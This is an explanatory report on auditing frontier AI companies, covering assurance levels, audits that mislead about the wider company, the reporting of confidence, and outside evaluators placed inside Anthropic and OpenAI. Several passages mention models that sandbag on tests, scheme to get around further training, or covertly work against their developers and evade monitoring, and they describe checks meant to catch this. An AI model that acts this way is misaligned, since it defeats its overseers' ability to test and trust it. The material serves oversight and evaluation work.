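| Access | Several versions of one model through its programming interface, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training logs, full safety documents, staff in several departments | The weights of all models, training data, internal messages about safety, any person or process the auditor asks for | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections of buildings |
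| Methods | The auditor's own capability tests, limited red-teaming, a review of documents | Repeating a sample of the company's tests, extensive red-teaming, checks for sandbagging, matching the tested model to the released one | Automated monitoring of models and computing use, review of major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams, checks on the hardware, rewards for whistleblowers, attempts to defeat the monitoring |
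| Left untested | Most of what the company says | Whether the sampled areas are typical, and whether the company is actively deceiving the auditor | Whether the monitoring works, and whether at least one auditor is honest and competent | Wholly new ways to evade detection, unknown flaws in the cryptography |
| Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Possible already | Early to mid-2026 | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |
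| Rough cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call the limited level the peak of current practice, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach it. They want the limited level to be the minimum for all frontier developers and the moderate level to be the near-term goal for the leading ones. They think high assurance would be very difficult to achieve and very high assurance is infeasible for now. Their 2027 dates assume that large investments begin soon.

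The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. A limited audit could find that a model writes working attack code, or that a policy plainly contradicts the company's own documents. It would probably miss an ability that requires sophisticated elicitation, and it couldn't detect a model that the company never mentioned. At the moderate level, the auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly and should be able to catch sloppy work or cherry-picked results. The auditor tries to rule out deliberate deception only at the top two levels. The very high level borrows from arms control, in case the United States and China one day need to trust audits of each other's companies.

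A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

### Right about the system, wrong about the company

An auditor can be correct about everything in the audit and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen.

An audit can mislead readers by covering only the company's best-behaved system. A large developer has many versions of its models, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Suppose it has 12, and the safeguards on one of them don't work. If the company chooses which version to audit, it will probably choose one whose safeguards work. An auditor who picks one at random has a one in 12 chance of finding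 the problem, and an auditor who picks three at random has a one in four chance. Every finding about the tested versions may be true, but a reader who assumes those versions are typical will be wrong about the company.

The company may also change the model's configuration after the test. It may give the model a new tool, loosen a filter or send some users' requests to a different model, all without changing the audited weights. Differences in such settings explain why GPT-6 Astra refused far more biology questions than GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights.

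Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to study the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* moved toward this by assessing each of four companies as a whole, using the company's most capable internal model or models. METR intends to repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for a release.

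Some conclusions also stay valid for longer than others. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect findings about a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new jailbreaks. They expect findings about monitoring and access controls to last longer, and findings about who can stop a release to last longest. This is a problem for a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, because its report could be accurate about the company's committees but describe a model the company has already replaced.

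Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate should list the model version, settings and type of release it covers, and that the auditor should downgrade the certificate after a material change to any of them. They concede that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to count as material.

### "Unlikely, with low confidence"

Accountants already use two grades of assurance. For reasonable assurance, an auditor gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, for example that the accounts give a true and fair view. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and looking for odd figures, and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest a material error. "We found no evidence of the capability" is a conclusion of this limited kind. Readers can tell from the negative wording that the auditor did less work, but neither grade comes with a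 probability.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the American intelligence agencies' standard for written analysis, requires probability and confidence to be reported separately. It assigns a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood. "Unlikely" means 20% to 45%, and "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. Analysts may also state how confident they are in a judgement, which depends on the quantity and quality of their sources and on how well they understand the subject. The directive forbids them to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers might confuse the two.

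"Unlikely, with low confidence" would break that rule. It means that the best estimate of the chance is fairly low and that the evidence behind that estimate is weak, but some readers will take it as doubly reassuring, and others will take it to mean "we don't know".

Suppose two testers both estimate that a model's attacks on a network succeed 10% of the time, one from 10 successes in 100 runs and the other from one success in 10. The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 5% to 18% for the first tester and 0.3% to 45% for the second. If each then makes five more runs and sees three successes, the first tester's estimate rises to 12% and the second's to 27%. An official who had heard only "10%" from both could not have known which estimate was likely to change more.

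*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the distinction with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun, and such predictions have come true 95% of the time. The prediction is about the weather, while the 95% describes how reliable such forecasts are. The analogy is helpful but incomplete, because someone who knows nothing else about tomorrow should put the chance of sun at 95%. To judge how firm that figure is, they would also need to know whether the record covers 20 forecasts or 2,000. AI auditors have almost no such record, because few of their conclusions have yet proved right or wrong.

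Medicine has a more detailed scale. Reviewers who use the GRADE system rate the evidence for each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if:

- the studies were open to bias
- their results conflict
- they tested different people or treatments from the ones in question
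- the estimates are imprecise
- studies with unwelcome results seem to have gone unpublished

They can raise it for other reasons, such as a very large effect.

The eight-week laboratory trial described earlier would start at high certainty because it was randomised. A reviewer asking whether today's models help novices make a pathogen might lower the rating by one grade for the wide confidence interval and by another because participants used older models and harmless materials, which would leave it at low. The rating would apply to the evidence on this question, so the same trial could get a higher rating for a narrower question about growing cells in 2025.

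GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the advice. Doctors may strongly recommend a treatment on low-certainty evidence if the patient is likely to die without it. Anthropic and OpenAI reasoned similarly when they added safeguards as a precaution. A scale like this would have let them report weak evidence alongside a firm decision.

### A high level can rest on weak tests

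Brundage and colleagues write that each level describes how confident the auditor is, and that a conclusion at the high level is "highly likely to be true". But they define the levels mainly by time, access and methods, which don't determine how likely a conclusion is to be true. An auditor could spend three years at a company, read every message about safety, and still judge the biological risk from 33 easy multiple-choice questions.

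Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company has hidden something important and, independently, a 20% chance that the tests are too weak to reveal a dangerous capability. The chance that neither problem undermines a reassuring conclusion is then 72%. Complete access might rule out concealment, which would raise the figure to 80%. Tests strong enough to reveal the capability would raise it to 90% without any extra access. In practice, access and testing overlap, because auditors who can train the model further have a better chance of bringing out a hidden ability if they use that access well.

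One of the proposal's own examples, at the moderate level, has this weakness. In it, an auditor repeats the company's capability tests and confirms that the company followed its release procedure. That would show that the company reported its results honestly, but if the tests measured the wrong thing, the auditor would get the same wrong answer.

Wider coverage may make test results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, one of Brundage's co-authors, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents adds sources of variation to the result. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about settings other than those tested.

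Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to check in every audit that each test measures what it is meant to measure and resembles real use, that the elicitation is strong enough, and that the safeguards withstand determined attack. Auditors would choose their own measures and pass marks, ideally registering them before seeing the results. They would record enough detail for a colleague to repeat the work. An oversight body could then redo some audits and check whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

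If auditors did all this, the objection would be much weaker. But these are general principles, and a reader who sees only "AAL-3" can't tell how well the auditor followed them. The paper acknowledges that there are no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for these audits. Agreement between two auditors wouldn't show that their tests were good, since both could have used the same poor benchmark. A second grade for the quality of the tests, perhaps modelled on GRADE, would help readers more than a finer scale of access.

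### How doubts add up in a safety case

Confidence in a safety case can be much lower than confidence in any one step of its argument. Suppose a company argues that its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack, and the argument needs all five of these claims:

1. The tests cover the kinds of attack that matter.
2. They are no harder than real attacks.
3. The testers brought out the most the model can do.
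4. The model didn't underperform on purpose.
5. The released version is no more capable than the tested one.

If the company is 95% sure of each claim and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

A reader who saw "95%" beside every step might assume that the conclusion was about as certain, when there is nearly a one in four chance that some step is false. Longer arguments fare worse:

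| Steps, all needed | Confidence in the whole if each step is 95% certain | Certainty each step needs for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 99.0% |
| 7 | 70% | 99.3% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 8% | 99.9% |

Barrett and colleagues worked through the seven-step case using a small fragment of a published safety case on cyberattacks. They doubted that anyone could justify 99.3% confidence in steps that involve judgements about the future. A full safety case would also have many more than seven steps.

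The doubts may not be independent. If poor elicitation would undermine several steps, those steps will tend to fail together, and the overall confidence will be higher than the product of the confidence in each step. Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives a lower limit on the overall confidence, however the doubts overlap. With five doubts of 5% each, the overall confidence can't be below 75%, and it is 95% if the five steps either all hold or all fail.

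These figures measure how likely the company's argument is to hold, not how likely the model is to be safe. A model may be harmless even if the argument is flawed. A company can also support the same conclusion with separate arguments, such as that the model lacks the ability and that its safeguards would stop an attack anyway. If each argument has a 77% chance of holding and they fail independently, the chance that at least one holds is about 95%. Barrett and colleagues mention combining arguments this way as a possible solution but leave open whether it can provide the confidence needed for catastrophic risks.

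A company might also be able to argue with more confidence for a more modest claim. For example, it could claim that the chance of cyber damage above some amount is no more than 1%, instead of claiming that the model poses no cyber risk, which is very hard to support. This would give readers a likelihood and let them judge the confidence separately.

Estimating the percentage for each step is probably the weakest part of the method. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate how likely each of eight objections to the cyber safety case was to be valid. Seven got estimates between 62% and 73%, including 68% for the objection that combined scores miss real capabilities. The eighth, that a scheming model could get around further training, got 19%. If these estimates are correct and the objections are independent, the chance that none of them is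 valid is about 0.03%.

The estimates concerned a template that nobody had yet tried to improve, and the researchers expected further work to remove or reduce most of the objections. Repeating the procedure ten times gave similar answers, with a standard deviation of four to seven percentage points. This shows that the method is consistent, but it could still be inaccurate because the same models may make the same mistake every time. The researchers found it hard to produce credible numbers, but thought that trying to do so exposed weak points in the argument. They want outside reviewers to look for such weaknesses too, since people who build a safety case are motivated to believe it.

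### Accreditation and early pilots

A confidence scale won't help readers much if anyone can award the grades. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification in AI, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements for specialties such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Unaccredited experts could do technical work under a lead auditor, who would be responsible for the whole audit. A separate body, modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors, would inspect audits and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

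They also want auditors to depend less on the companies they audit. At the high level, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit. This wouldn't make auditors fully independent, since METR takes no payment for its evaluations but still relies on developers for access. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the authors think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

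Brundage, in *The Launch of AVERI*, describes AVERI as closer to a think tank. It plans some pilot audits to show that the idea works, but doesn't intend to become a large auditor. The technology for the top levels is still at an early stage. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested secure computing environments that let an evaluator examine a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, but so far only on small systems that aren't in public use.

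### Evaluators inside the companies

A simpler way to watch a company continuously is to put an auditor inside it. American regulators do this at the largest banks and at nuclear power plants, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it as a route to high assurance. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Unlike the regulators' inspectors, who have legal powers, these evaluators would work there by invitation.

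Anthropic first chose Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to keep consulting and auditing strictly separate. Faculty may do excellent work, but if it angered Anthropic, Accenture could lose other business as well as the audit fee.

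In the same pledge, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI called for "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it would only redact confidential information, not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

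The companies have secrets to protect. Reuters reports that they worried about evaluators taking ideas to rivals, and discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. That might prevent leaks, but it could also discourage staff from speaking frankly to the evaluators, which is much of the reason for having evaluators inside the company.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. It also gave them company hardware and a place to work, and kept no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. This arrangement looks much closer to Amodei's pledge than Anthropic's terms for new firms do.

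METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic began before the pledge and is separate from it, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in the statement ETV Bharat published. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted information. The assessment involved 11 weeks of work and used internal data and staff interviews, so it resembles a moderate-assurance audit, though it covered only one subject.

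OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will do:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish what it finds.
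- **METR** will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

Depending on the task, the assessors can see source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, and can talk to the researchers and engineers responsible. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, didn't mention Altman's pledge.

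These projects would be hard to place at a single assurance level. An assessor who reads source code and training data has some of the access of a high-assurance audit, but one who studies a single training run may learn little about the rest of the company. A reader who saw only the higher level could make the mistake that Brundage and colleagues warn about. Their proposed report format partly guards against this by requiring the auditor to state the audit's level, what it covered and what it left out.
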